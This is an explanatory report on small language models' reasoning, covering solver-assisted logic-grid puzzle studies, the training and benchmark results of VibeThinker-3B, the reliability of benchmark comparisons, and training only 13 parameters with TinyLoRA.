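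Going from 8 to 405 billion parameters doubled the score on small puzzles but barely changed it on large ones. Repeated attempts looked more promising. With 128 attempts per puzzle, GPT-4o got at least one correct answer for 69.1% of puzzles, but a majority vote among the attempts was correct for only 37.6%. A program could pick out the correct attempt by checking it against the clues, but someone would first have to put the clues into machine-readable form, and the program could then solve the puzzle itself.

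The last two models in the table, both early reasoning models, did far better. Two other versions of o1 wrote over 5,000 hidden tokens per puzzle on average, about ten times as many as GPT-4o.

Lin and colleagues called the decline with puzzle size a "curse of complexity" and thought it pointed to inherent limits. Much smaller models have since matched the scores of 2025's large ones. In *The Bicameral Model*, Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026) report that Qwen3-0.6B solves 37.5% of puzzles with up to 32,000 tokens for each, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 4.9% without a reasoning trace. In June 2026, o3-mini had the highest score on the public leaderboard, 91.7%. Since that model dates from January 2025, the leaderboard is weak evidence of how well today's closed flagships perform.

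### Translating the clues

In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) had the model translate the puzzle and used a solver for the search. The model first rewrites the text so that every value includes its category, as in "drink_milk". It then declares the number of houses, the number of clues and the categories, and turns each clue into a call to one of ten ready-made functions. Clue 4 above becomes a call to the "directly left of" function, with cooking and milk as arguments. The researchers prompted the model to translate each clue separately and not to solve anything.

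A program converts these calls into an exact cover problem, which means choosing a set of options that covers every item exactly once. Here the items are the clues and the cells of the grid. In a row of three houses, clue 4 has two options: the cook in house 1 and milk in house 2, or the cook in house 2 and milk in house 3. The solver, MiniExact, must choose one option for each clue and one value for each cell, and all choices that involve the same value must place it in the same house. If there is no solution, or more than one, the program reports this to the model and prompts it to correct the calls.

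Skaisgiris and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones. In Logic-LM, the model writes all the variables and constraints as text for a general constraint solver. In Logic.py, the model writes them in a small language based on Python, and the system returns errors for it to correct. The next table shows the percentage of ZebraLogic puzzles solved by models from the Qwen3 family. The 30B model is sparse, with about 3 billion active parameters.

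| Model | Plain answer | Logic-LM | Logic.py | Exact cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 1.7B | 44.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 28.1 |
| 4B | 52.7 | 25.6 | 68.0 | 84.9 |
| 8B | 51.8 | 18.9 | 74.3 | 88.3 |
| 14B | 56.9 | 29.0 | 83.5 | 94.4 |
| 30B | 54.2 | 31.1 | 93.3 | 95.6 |

For the 4B model, the results by puzzle size were:

| Method | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
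| Plain answer | 98.4 | 71.1 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Logic-LM | 25.9 | 26.4 | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| Logic.py | 82.5 | 72.5 | 65.5 | 41.0 |
| Exact cover | 96.6 | 96.8 | 83.0 | 51.5 |

Devstral Small 2, an open-weight 24B model from the French company Mistral, had the best result, at 97.9%. The exact cover method did not score highest with every model. With a later 4B version of Qwen3 that answers without a reasoning trace, it scored 65.7%, while Logic.py scored 80.2%.

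The plain scores are too low a measure of what these models can do alone, because Skaisgiris and colleagues stopped them after 4,096 tokens. The o1 models used more than that on average. The 0.6B model scored 24.1%, compared with the 37.5% that Flamant and colleagues got with a much higher limit. The 4,096-token limit also lowered the exact cover method's scores. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the method solved 33.5% of the extra-large puzzles but 94.2% of a new set of still larger ones, which had up to 10^30 possible assignments. The obvious difference is that the limit for the new set was 30,720 tokens.

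These larger puzzles allow a fairer comparison, since the models also had 30,720 tokens when they answered without the solver. The set has 400 puzzles, the biggest with eight houses and ten attributes. No model solved more than 1.3% of them alone, and every trace by gpt-oss-20b hit the token limit before reaching an answer. With the exact-cover solver, gpt-oss-20b solved 84.8%.

### Why translation is easier than search

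A ZebraLogic puzzle has 10.4 clues on average, and a model can translate each one independently. The translation work grows with the number of clues, while the number of possible assignments grows factorially. From the small puzzles to the very largest, gpt-oss-20b's translation time rose about tenfold, while the number of assignments rose by a factor of at least 10^29.

In a search, each step also depends on earlier ones. A model that places Arnold in the wrong house will base later deductions on that mistake. To recover, it has to detect the contradiction and work out which step to undo. A model that translates the puzzle for a solver never has to backtrack like this.

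When a solver takes over the search, as in Logic-LM, the 4B model's scores are low but nearly the same for small and extra-large puzzles. The model evidently fails at writing a correct specification, which a bigger puzzle makes only slightly harder. The exact cover method requires less writing, since the model only has to choose a function and fill in its arguments.

Translation still has to be very accurate, because one mistranslated clue can make the whole solution wrong. Errors add up across clues as they do across the steps of a long proof. If errors are independent, a model that translates 99% of clues correctly gets every clue right in about 90% of ten-clue puzzles, while one that translates 90% correctly does so in only about 35%. A moderate improvement in translating single clues can therefore produce a jump like the one between the 1.7B and 4B models.

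### What happens when a clue is mistranslated

The three-house puzzle shows what can follow from a mistake:

- If the model translates clue 5 as "Eric drinks water", Eric has two drinks and there is no solution. The program notices and asks for a correction.
- If it drops the "not" from clue 6, milk moves to house 2 and two solutions remain. The program notices this too.
- If it drops the "not" from clue 3, there is exactly one solution, with Peter as the photographer and Eric as the gardener. It is wrong, and the program accepts it.

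The feedback therefore catches only some errors. It also relies on a zebra puzzle having exactly one solution. A hospital's duty rota usually has many acceptable solutions, so finding several would not indicate an error.

Skaisgiris and colleagues examined the 21 puzzles that Devstral Small 2 failed to solve. Translation errors caused 18 of the failures. The model produced no calls in six cases, left out or invented something in ten, and misread an ambiguous clue in two. One ambiguous clue mentioned "the person who has a cat", but the puzzle listed a cat under both pets and animals. The model chose the wrong category, which left the puzzle without a solution. In the other three cases, the solver found the right answer, but the program lost part of it when converting it back into a table.

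Irrelevant sentences would be another problem. Bruun and Smart added some to their puzzles, such as a remark that the handball player knows that snails are molluscs. Adding five of them lowered o3-mini's accuracy on puzzles with four houses and five attributes by 15 ± 7 percentage points. The exact cover method would need changes to handle such sentences, because it requires one function call per clue and none of its functions fit them.

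### Models too small to translate

The Qwen3 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters did better alone than with any of the three solver methods. Flamant and colleagues found the same with Qwen3-0.6B. When they explained a solver's input language in the prompt, the model made no successful queries in 1,000 puzzles, and its score fell from 37.5% to 24.6%.

Training can change this. Flamant and colleagues ran two copies of the 0.6B model side by side. One worked on the puzzle while the other wrote constraints for Z3, a widely used solver. A small network of 21 million parameters passed signals between the two copies' internal states, and they trained only this network. The pair solved an average of 64.7% of ZebraLogic puzzles over five training runs, and 36.7% of the extra-large ones.

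The skill depended heavily on familiar wording. A pair that solved 81.1% of Flamant and colleagues' own puzzles solved only 10.3% of ZebraLogic when the training puzzles did not use ZebraLogic's phrasing for clues. An organisation that trained such a small translator would have to test it on sentences its own staff write.

### Training with a solver that checks each step

A solver can also help train a model that then runs without it. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the models write each reasoning step both in English and as a formula, and Z3 checks the formulas. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would check only the finished grid.

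Ali and colleagues reward a step if it is novel, meaning that it follows from the clues but does not merely restate a clue or follow from earlier steps and the general rules of the puzzle. Suppose the model has established that Eric lives in house 3. "Arnold does not live in house 3" is true but not novel, because each house has one resident. "Arnold lives in house 2" is novel, since it also requires clue 1. "Peter lives in house 2" contradicts the clues and costs the model part of its reward. The full reward is

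*R* = *B* + (0.5 + 0.5*A*) × *P*

*B* = 0.15 × readable + 0.10 × format + 0.60*A*

*P* = 0.40 × novel + 0.30 × consistent − 0.15 × contradictory

where *A* is 1 for a completely correct grid and 0 otherwise. "Readable" means that the solver can parse the output, and "consistent" that the steps agree with the model's final answer. If the model's version of the clues contradicts itself, only *B* counts. Good steps thus earn something even when the answer is wrong, but only half as much.

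They trained on 250 ZebraLogic puzzles and tested on 700 others, without a solver to correct the answers. The first two columns of results show the better of two prompt styles.

| Model | Before training | Reward for the answer only | Reward for steps as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9% | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24.0% | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 70.9% | 77.9% |

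Rewarding only the answer accounts for most of the 4B model's improvement. Some of that gain may come from learning to finish within the limit of about 8,000 tokens. Before training, many attempts probably ended without an answer, since a wrong grid usually contains many correct cells, yet the model's share of correct cells was no higher than its share of solved puzzles.

Checking the steps added 6 to 15 points, with the largest gain for the smallest model. Without the reward for novelty, the 4B model fell to 61.4%, below the version trained on answers alone, and its failed attempts averaged 49 steps. The reward shortened failed attempts to about 9 steps and shortened successful ones too, which saves time on a local machine.

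Long searches remained difficult after training. The trained 4B model solved 91.5% of small puzzles, 78.3% of large ones and 20.4% of extra-large ones. The untrained Qwen3-4B solved 51.5% of the extra-large puzzles when it could pass them to MiniExact.

### Comparing a model with a system

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, December 2025) reports that a small model with a solver beat two closed models on harder logic-grid puzzles, though all three are older models. The small model was CodeLlama-13B, an open-weight model from 2023, which wrote Python programs for a constraint solver. It was given one worked example and up to ten tries if its code contained errors. The harder puzzles have either three houses and at least four attributes, or four or more houses and any number of attributes, which makes 18 sizes in all. CodeLlama-13B solved 20.0%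 of these puzzles, compared with 12.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.9% for GPT-4o, both without a solver. It did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 14 of the 18 sizes and worse on one, and neither model solved any puzzles of the other three sizes. Both closed models did better than CodeLlama-13B on the easier puzzles.

This arguably compares two different things, because the solver, not CodeLlama, searched for the solution. The result shows only that a solver searches better than GPT-4o, not that a 13B model reasons as well as GPT-4o. When He and Wang gave GPT-4o the same solver, its overall score rose from 28.2% to 71.7%, about twice CodeLlama's 35.2%. GPT-4o was also better at translating the puzzles for the solver. Flamant and colleagues likewise point out that the large models they cite for comparison had no solver.

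The objection is right about where the reasoning ability comes from. The 4B model's 85% should not count as evidence that 4 billion parameters are enough to solve these puzzles, especially since people wrote the ten functions and chose how to represent the problem. But it doesn't matter to someone who needs a timetable which component found it. A solver is an ordinary program and can run on the same computer as the model, so the text can stay in-house. For large puzzles, adding a solver helps far more than moving from an 8B to a 405B model did in 2025.

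For that person, the fair comparison is between a small and a large model that both have a solver. None of these studies tested a current closed flagship model with one. With a solver, an open-weight 24B model gets 97.9% of ZebraLogic puzzles right, so a larger model could gain at most about two points. The 4B model gets about 85% right, so size still matters at the lower end.

How far this carries over to other problems depends on whether they state their rules. He and Wang found that solvers help when a problem requires a lot of search and few unstated assumptions. On EntailmentBank, a set of questions that require combining facts stated in ordinary English, GPT-4o scored 81.8% by reasoning in words and 27.4% when it had to write a Prolog program. Its programs often left out rules that a human reader would take for granted. Room allocation and exam timetabling problems state most of their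 rules outright, and a programmer can write functions for them in advance.

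## VibeThinker-3B: a small model with high scores in competition mathematics

The Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, in June 2026. Its reported scores in competition mathematics are close to those of models more than 200 times its size. It works without a solver, whereas the small models in the logic-grid studies did well on large puzzles only when an exact solver did the searching.

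Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) infer from these scores in *VibeThinker-3B* that a model needs few parameters for reasoning with checkable answers but many for knowledge. Independent research supports the claim about knowledge. The claim about reasoning holds up better for mathematics than for programming, where VibeThinker-3B falls well behind on a hard test.

### Training in stages

Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model for programming from Alibaba's Qwen team, rather than pretraining their own. For further training, they collected mostly mathematics problems with a trustworthy answer and programming problems with tests. They also made new problems from these, for instance by combining concepts or changing a constraint. The new problems had no known answers, so they sampled several solutions to each from stronger models and took the most common answer as correct. They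 then discarded solutions that had a wrong answer or failed the tests, and examples that shared runs of words with the benchmarks they planned to use.

The training data for VibeThinker-3B kept several different solutions to each problem to prepare the model for later reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a successful method more likely only if the model sometimes tries it, so it helps if the model has already seen several ways to solve a problem.

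Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model in two rounds. They first trained it on the whole collection five times, then twice on a harder selection of solutions. These solutions were at least 5,000 tokens long and were for problems that the earlier VibeThinker-1.5B had failed in at least six of eight attempts. During both rounds, they saved intermediate versions of the model. For each subject, they picked a version that found many different valid solutions, judged by pass@k instead of pass@1, and merged these versions by combining their parameters.

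Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed, on mathematics, then programming, then science. The model attempts each problem several times, and the share of correct attempts, *p*, determines how much the problem counts:

*w* = exp(−γ*D*), with *D* = *p* ln(*p*/0.5) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.5)

*D* measures how far *p* is from one half, and the constant γ sets how strongly that distance lowers a problem's weight. With γ = 1, a problem that the model solves in four of eight attempts has a weight of 1, while one that it solves in seven attempts, or in only one, has a weight of 0.73. The model has little left to learn from problems it almost always solves, and few successes to learn from on problems it almost never solves. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced this weighting for the 1.5B model.

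The developers first limited the 1.5B model to 16,000 tokens per attempt and later raised the limit to 32,000. A tight limit at the start made the 3B model cut its reasoning short, and it did not fully recover when the limit rose, so Xu and colleagues allowed it 64,000 tokens from the beginning.

Xu and colleagues then added a training phase in mathematics that favours shorter solutions. If two attempts are correct, one with 10,000 tokens and one with 20,000, the shorter earns 1.2 points and the longer 0.8, instead of 1 each. A wrong attempt still earns nothing. This might help with the endless traces that kept Qwen3.5-4B from answering in PROLONG, but Xu and colleagues do not report trace lengths before or after the phase.

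Raschka explains in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that a model trained on one subject after another can lose some of what it learned earlier. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues collected correct solutions from the versions saved after training on mathematics, programming and science, and fine-tuned a single model on all of them. They preferred solutions to which that model still gave a fairly low probability, since it had more to learn from those. The final stage was reinforcement learning to improve instruction following. A program checked requirements such as the number of items or a required keyword, and other models graded the open-ended answers.

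Raschka points out that Xu and colleagues did not test the model with individual stages left out, so each stage's contribution is unknown. Their combined effect is clearly large, since similar training raised the 1.5B model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 6.7% to 80.3%. That training took 3,900 hours of graphics-card time and cost about $7,800, excluding the pretraining of the base model. Xu and colleagues have not disclosed the cost of the 3B model.

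Both models also learned from the solutions of stronger models. Their scores are evidence that a few billion parameters are enough for this skill, but not that a small model could have learned it without larger ones.

### Scores against larger models

The table compares the scores, in percent, of VibeThinker-3B, another small model and four larger ones. The AIME has 30 problems a year, all with whole-number answers. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. LiveCodeBench and OJBench consist of programming problems with automatically tested solutions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

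| Model | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.2 | 75.6 | 81.9 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 (1,000B) | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

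The AIME score attracts the most attention but is the least informative, because the test is close to saturated. Xu and colleagues list AIME 2026 scores for nine leading models, all between 89.8% and 95.8%, a range of less than two problems. VibeThinker-3B leads Gemini 3 Pro, Google's flagship of late 2025, by less than one problem.

IMO-AnswerBench separates the models better than the AIME does. Qwen3.5-4B trails VibeThinker-3B by 28 points on IMO-AnswerBench, compared with 10 on the AIME. With 400 problems, each score has a margin of error of about four points in either direction, so the difference between VibeThinker-3B and DeepSeek V3.2 could be due to chance, but the 7-point gap to Gemini 3 Pro probably is not. VibeThinker-3B's score is still remarkable for a model with 3 billion parameters, and it is the best evidence in the table for Xu and colleagues' claim.

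### A vote weighted by checked claims

Xu and colleagues also report higher scores from a method they call claim-level reliability assessment. The model attempts each problem 32 times. From each attempt it extracts the final answer and five claims on which the solution depends, for example that a certain equation has no negative solutions. It then tries to confirm or refute each claim. The attempt's reliability is

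*r* = (confirmed claims / 5)^5

so an attempt with all five claims confirmed counts as 1, one with four as 0.8^5 = 0.33, and one with three as 0.08. For every distinct answer, a program adds up the reliability of the attempts that reached it, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Suppose three attempts give the answer 12, each with four of five claims confirmed, and one attempt gives 15 with all five confirmed. A simple majority vote would choose 12. The weighted vote gives 12 a score of 3 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.98 and 15 a score of 1, so 15 wins narrowly. The share of confirmed claims is raised to the fifth power because one false step can ruin a whole solution.

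The method raised the AIME 2026 score from 94.3% to 97.1% and the IMO-AnswerBench score from 76.4% to 80.6%. Xu and colleagues give no score for an ordinary majority vote over the same 32 attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from checking the claims and how much from making more attempts. The same model writes and checks the solutions, so an error it makes consistently will pass the check. The gain on GPQA Diamond was 2.7 points, which is unsurprising if the model often lacks the fact it needs.

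Raschka keeps these results apart from the ordinary scores because they take so much more computation. On a local machine generating 50 tokens a second, 32 traces of 20,000 tokens each would take three and a half hours one after another. Running them in parallel is faster but needs more memory. Raschka lists 36 layers and 2 key-value heads for the model, which implies about 37 kilobytes of cache per token, or 24 GB for all 32 traces, compared with 1.9 GB for the model itself at 4 bits.

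### The compression-coverage hypothesis

Xu and colleagues explain their results with what they call the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Solving a checkable problem means searching, testing constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. The same few procedures apply to many problems, so training can compress them into a small set of parameters. Factoring, for instance, helps solve countless equations. But a model that answers questions about many isolated facts, such as the year a particular hacking contest began, has to store each one, because knowing it helps with hardly anything else.

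VibeThinker-3B's developers think that large models will remain the natural choice for breadth of knowledge, and that small ones can match them on problems where a program can check the answer. They do not claim that a 3B model can replace a large one in general.

Li, who estimated the sizes of closed models from their recall of rare facts, had proposed a similar division two months earlier. Li treats a model's parameters as the sum of three shares:

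*N* = *N*(facts) + *N*(procedures) + *N*(language)

Better training can shrink the shares for procedures and language, but the share for facts has a lower limit, because a fact that can't be derived from others takes a minimum number of bits to store.

This fits Li's finding that newer models recall no more rare facts than older ones of the same size. Other researchers have observed a "Densing Law", in which the number of parameters needed for the same capability halves about every three and a half months. If factual recall followed this law, the share of Li's questions that a model of a given size answers correctly would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year.

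### Knowledge and programming scores under the hypothesis

If the hypothesis is right, VibeThinker-3B should be close to the best models on checkable problems and far behind on knowledge questions. The next table gives Gemini 3 Pro's lead on each test, in percentage points and as the ratio of the two models' odds of a correct answer. The odds ratio helps because a 20-point gap is a smaller difference near the middle of the scale than near the top.

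| Test | Gemini 3 Pro's lead in points | Odds compared with VibeThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | −2.6 | 0.7 times |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.7 | 1.5 times |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 7.2 | 1.7 times |
| OJBench | 20.2 | 2.3 times |
| GPQA Diamond | 21.7 | 4.8 times |

GPQA Diamond has the largest gap by either measure, as the hypothesis predicts, but the test measures stored knowledge imperfectly. Qwen3.5-4B, with a third more parameters, scores 6 points higher than VibeThinker-3B. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus has 14 billion parameters and scores 81.9%, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2 with 671 billion. Something other than size, perhaps the choice of training data, must account for a good part of these scores. VibeThinker-3B began as a model for programming, which may have left it with less scientific knowledge than a general model of the same size. GPQA questions require a lot of knowledge,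 but because they are multiple-choice, a program can still check the answers. Xu and colleagues used option matching as a reward when they trained on science.

The OJBench result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. A program checks every solution, yet VibeThinker-3B trails Gemini 3 Pro by 20 points, nearly as much as on GPQA. Competitive programmers rely on many known algorithms and data structures, so the model may lack knowledge here as well. That would be consistent with the idea that knowledge needs parameters, but checkability could no longer be used to identify tasks that suit a small model.

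Alternatively, small models may in fact reason less well, and the easier tests may be too close to saturation to show it. IMO-AnswerBench is some evidence against this, since it is far from saturated and the gap there is 7 points.

Xu and colleagues attributed the 1.5B model's lag in programming to its base model, which had been trained mostly on mathematics. The 3B model's results support this explanation only in part. With a base made for programming, the score on LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 51.1% to 80.2%, but a large gap remains on OJBench. The 3B model's 38.6% on that benchmark is still well above the 25.4% of OpenAI's o3 and level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, both flagship models of 2025.

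How few parameters reasoning needs is also an open question. The 1.5B model scored 50.4% on the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, and the 3B model scored 89.3%. The base model and the training changed along with the number of parameters, so the improvement cannot be attributed to size or training alone.

### How much knowledge fits

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a model can store by training models on controlled sets of facts, such as the capital of a country. They found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter is stored in 8 bits. A 7B model can therefore hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Li cites other researchers who put the figure at 3.6 bits per parameter.

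By this measure, a 3B model can store 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Li estimates that an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits, because there are around 500 plausible years and 2^9 = 512. The model could therefore store hundreds of millions of such dates, not counting the names that go with them. Given this capacity, it seems odd that small models contain so little factual knowledge.

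This is probably because 2 bits is a ceiling that models reach only under good conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training length and the amount of useless text in the data affect how much a model stores. Ordinary web text mentions an obscure fact a few times at most, among a lot of other material. Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, even if it saw each one 100 times. In Li's data for sparse models, total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters, so a sparse model can run as fast as a small model and recall facts like a larger one.

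Adding facts to a small model afterwards may make its recall less accurate. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) derives a limit under which a model with a fixed amount of memory recalls each fact less accurately as it holds more independent facts. The researchers test this by injecting known sets of facts into Qwen3 and other models and measuring recall as the number of facts grows.

Knowledge and reasoning also seem to need different balances of model size and training text. With a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, compared models trained on equal budgets to find the size that gave the lowest prediction error on each kind of task. The best size was larger for knowledge questions than for code, which benefited more from additional text.

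That finding fits the hypothesis, but it is about proportions and does not show that 3 billion parameters are enough for any particular kind of reasoning. The tests also used code rather than competition mathematics, and the study looked at pretraining, whereas VibeThinker-3B's scores come largely from post-training.

### Scores from different set-ups

Xu and colleagues ran VibeThinker-3B themselves but took the other models' scores from developers' reports and public leaderboards. Raschka advises caution about such comparisons because test conditions vary. For example, according to the report on the 1.5B model, "LiveCodeBench v6" can mean 131 problems from February to May 2025 or 454 problems from August 2024 onwards, and models generally score higher on the larger set. A difference of a point or two between models in such a comparison therefore means little.

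In April 2025, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues re-tested several small reasoning models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* and found that scores depended heavily on test conditions. Repeating a test with different random choices gave scores with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, shifted scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers shifted them by up to 8. On a test with 30 problems, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

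They then tested all the models under the same conditions and averaged ten runs. The table shows results for 1.5B models that other teams had trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
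| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR was reliably better than the starting model across tests, and even its score on AIME 2024 was 37.0%, below the 43.1% its developers had reported. Several other models gained much less on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that their developers had tuned them to the older test. Gains from fine-tuning on the reasoning traces of larger models were more reliable.

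The re-test came out before either VibeThinker model, so it does not show that their scores are inflated. Random variation between runs could not produce a rise as large as the 1.5B model's, from 6.7% to 80.3%. Both VibeThinker teams also averaged their AIME scores over 64 attempts per problem, far more than the minimum of ten runs that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend. But the re-test gives reason to doubt close rankings, and these figures do not establish whether VibeThinker-3B is slightly ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 on the AIME or slightly behind it.

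Averaging many attempts also cannot make up for a small number of problems, or for problems that resemble the training data. A separate dispute is whether the Qwen2.5 base models were contaminated. The developers reply that the 2025 competitions took place after Alibaba released the base model for VibeThinker-1.5B. That is a good answer for the base model, but not for the training material they added later. For that material, they rely on filtering out overlapping text.

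### Thirty-two new programming problems

Xu and colleagues also tested the 3B model on LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. The model passed 123 of 128 submissions (96.1%), compared with 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6.

VibeThinker-3B passed 123 of 128 submissions, but the test has only 32 problems. There were eight contests with four problems each, and the model attempted each problem four times. The Decoder's news article *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* mistakenly describes the result as 123 of 128 problems solved. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Four of VibeThinker-3B's five failures came in a single contest, where seven other models also passed exactly 12 of 16 submissions. All eight models probably failed the same problem on all four attempts.

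A single problem changes a score by about 3 points, so the test cannot rank models whose scores differ by only a few submissions. GPT-5 mini also scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on it, which may reflect the settings used for the leaderboard scores more than the models' ability.

The model solved nearly all of the problems, which were new, so it cannot simply have memorised their solutions. The problems seem to have been much easier than those in OJBench, where the model scored 38.6%.

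### Outside mathematics and code

Xu and colleagues also tested how well VibeThinker-3B follows explicit instructions, such as using a given keyword or a set number of items. It scored 93.4% on the IFEval test and 74.5% on IFBench, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.4%. The long training in mathematics evidently left the model able to follow instructions. But the last stage of training rewarded it for meeting very similar requirements, so these scores are weak evidence of how it handles tasks it was not trained on.

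Neither VibeThinker report includes a test on deduction with made-up names or on logic-grid puzzles. These tasks would be a good test of the hypothesis that reasoning compresses into a reusable core, because they require almost no knowledge and a program can check the answers. If the hypothesis is right, a model this strong in mathematics should also do much better than Qwen3.5-4B on PROLONG, without any training on Prolog.

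The developers recommend VibeThinker-3B for competition-style mathematics, programming and science with checkable answers, and suggest larger models for broad knowledge, according to *VibeThinker 3B MLX*, a copy of the model's download page on Hugging Face. Raschka adds that the developers did not train it to call tools, such as a search engine, or to work as a programming agent.

Independent evidence from other areas consists mostly of single prompts. One user of the forum Hacker News gave a 4-bit version a puzzle that small models had always failed. Someone puts a strawberry in a cup, turns the cup upside down on a table, then lifts the cup and puts it in the microwave. The model correctly answered that the strawberry was still on the table. Another user asked whether it had learned common sense or just this well-known puzzle, and proposed a variant in which the cup stands on a saucer and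 both go into the microwave. A model that had memorised the usual answer would wrongly say that the strawberry was still on the table. A third user wrote that the model could hardly use tools or keep up a conversation beyond one or two messages.

Several people in the same discussion hoped to combine a small reasoning model with a search engine, so it could look up what it did not know. If knowledge and reasoning are as separable as Xu and colleagues suggest, this should work well. Others objected that a model needs knowledge to know what to look up. To answer a question about spin in table tennis, for example, it would have to connect the question with the Magnus effect, the sideways force on a spinning ball, before it could search for the right formula. Someone replied that an encyclopedia article on table tennis would supply that connection. VibeThinker-3B was not trained to search, so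 running it alone cannot settle the argument, but a user can paste the relevant article into the prompt and compare the model's answers with and without the article.

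## Training thirteen parameters: how much of reasoning is already in the base model

The small model VibeThinker-3B went through several long stages of training to reach its scores in competition mathematics. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes training only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%.

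Thirteen parameters can hardly contain a method for solving school mathematics problems, so the base model must already have had one, although Qwen2.5 had also memorised questions from several other mathematics tests. This conclusion does not extend to reasoning in general. In an experiment with artificial problems, a model trained with reinforcement learning found solutions that it had not found in 1,024 attempts per problem before the training.

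### A change of 26 bytes

The parameters in each layer of a language model form several large grids, called matrices. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, 196 in all. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that needs less computing power, freezes each original matrix *W* and trains only two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to *W*. At its smallest setting, LoRA still trains about 3 million parameters in an 8B model.

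Morris and colleagues shrank the adjustable part much further with a method they call TinyLoRA:

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ₙ*P*ₙ)*V*ᵀ

*U*, Σ and *V* come from a standard decomposition of *W* and represent the two directions in which that matrix has the strongest effect. The *P*s are small grids of random numbers, fixed before training. Training adjusts only the *v*s, and many matrices can share them. Thirteen numbers for 196 matrices is about one for every 15. Those 13 numbers determine all the differences between the finished model and the original, which span billions of entries.

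Training used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and went through GSM8K's 7,500 training problems three times, with four attempts at each. Training a single parameter raised accuracy by about 4 points, and training 120 instead of 13 brought it to 95%.

The starting accuracy is less certain than the final accuracy. It is 76% in this experiment, but another table in the paper gives 88.2% for the untrained model. A different prompt or answer format could explain the difference. If 88.2% is closer to what the model could already do, training the 13 parameters added about 3 percentage points rather than 15.

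For harder tests, Morris and colleagues trained the model on 8,523 difficult problems from a collection called MATH. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | No training | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All 7.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
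| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

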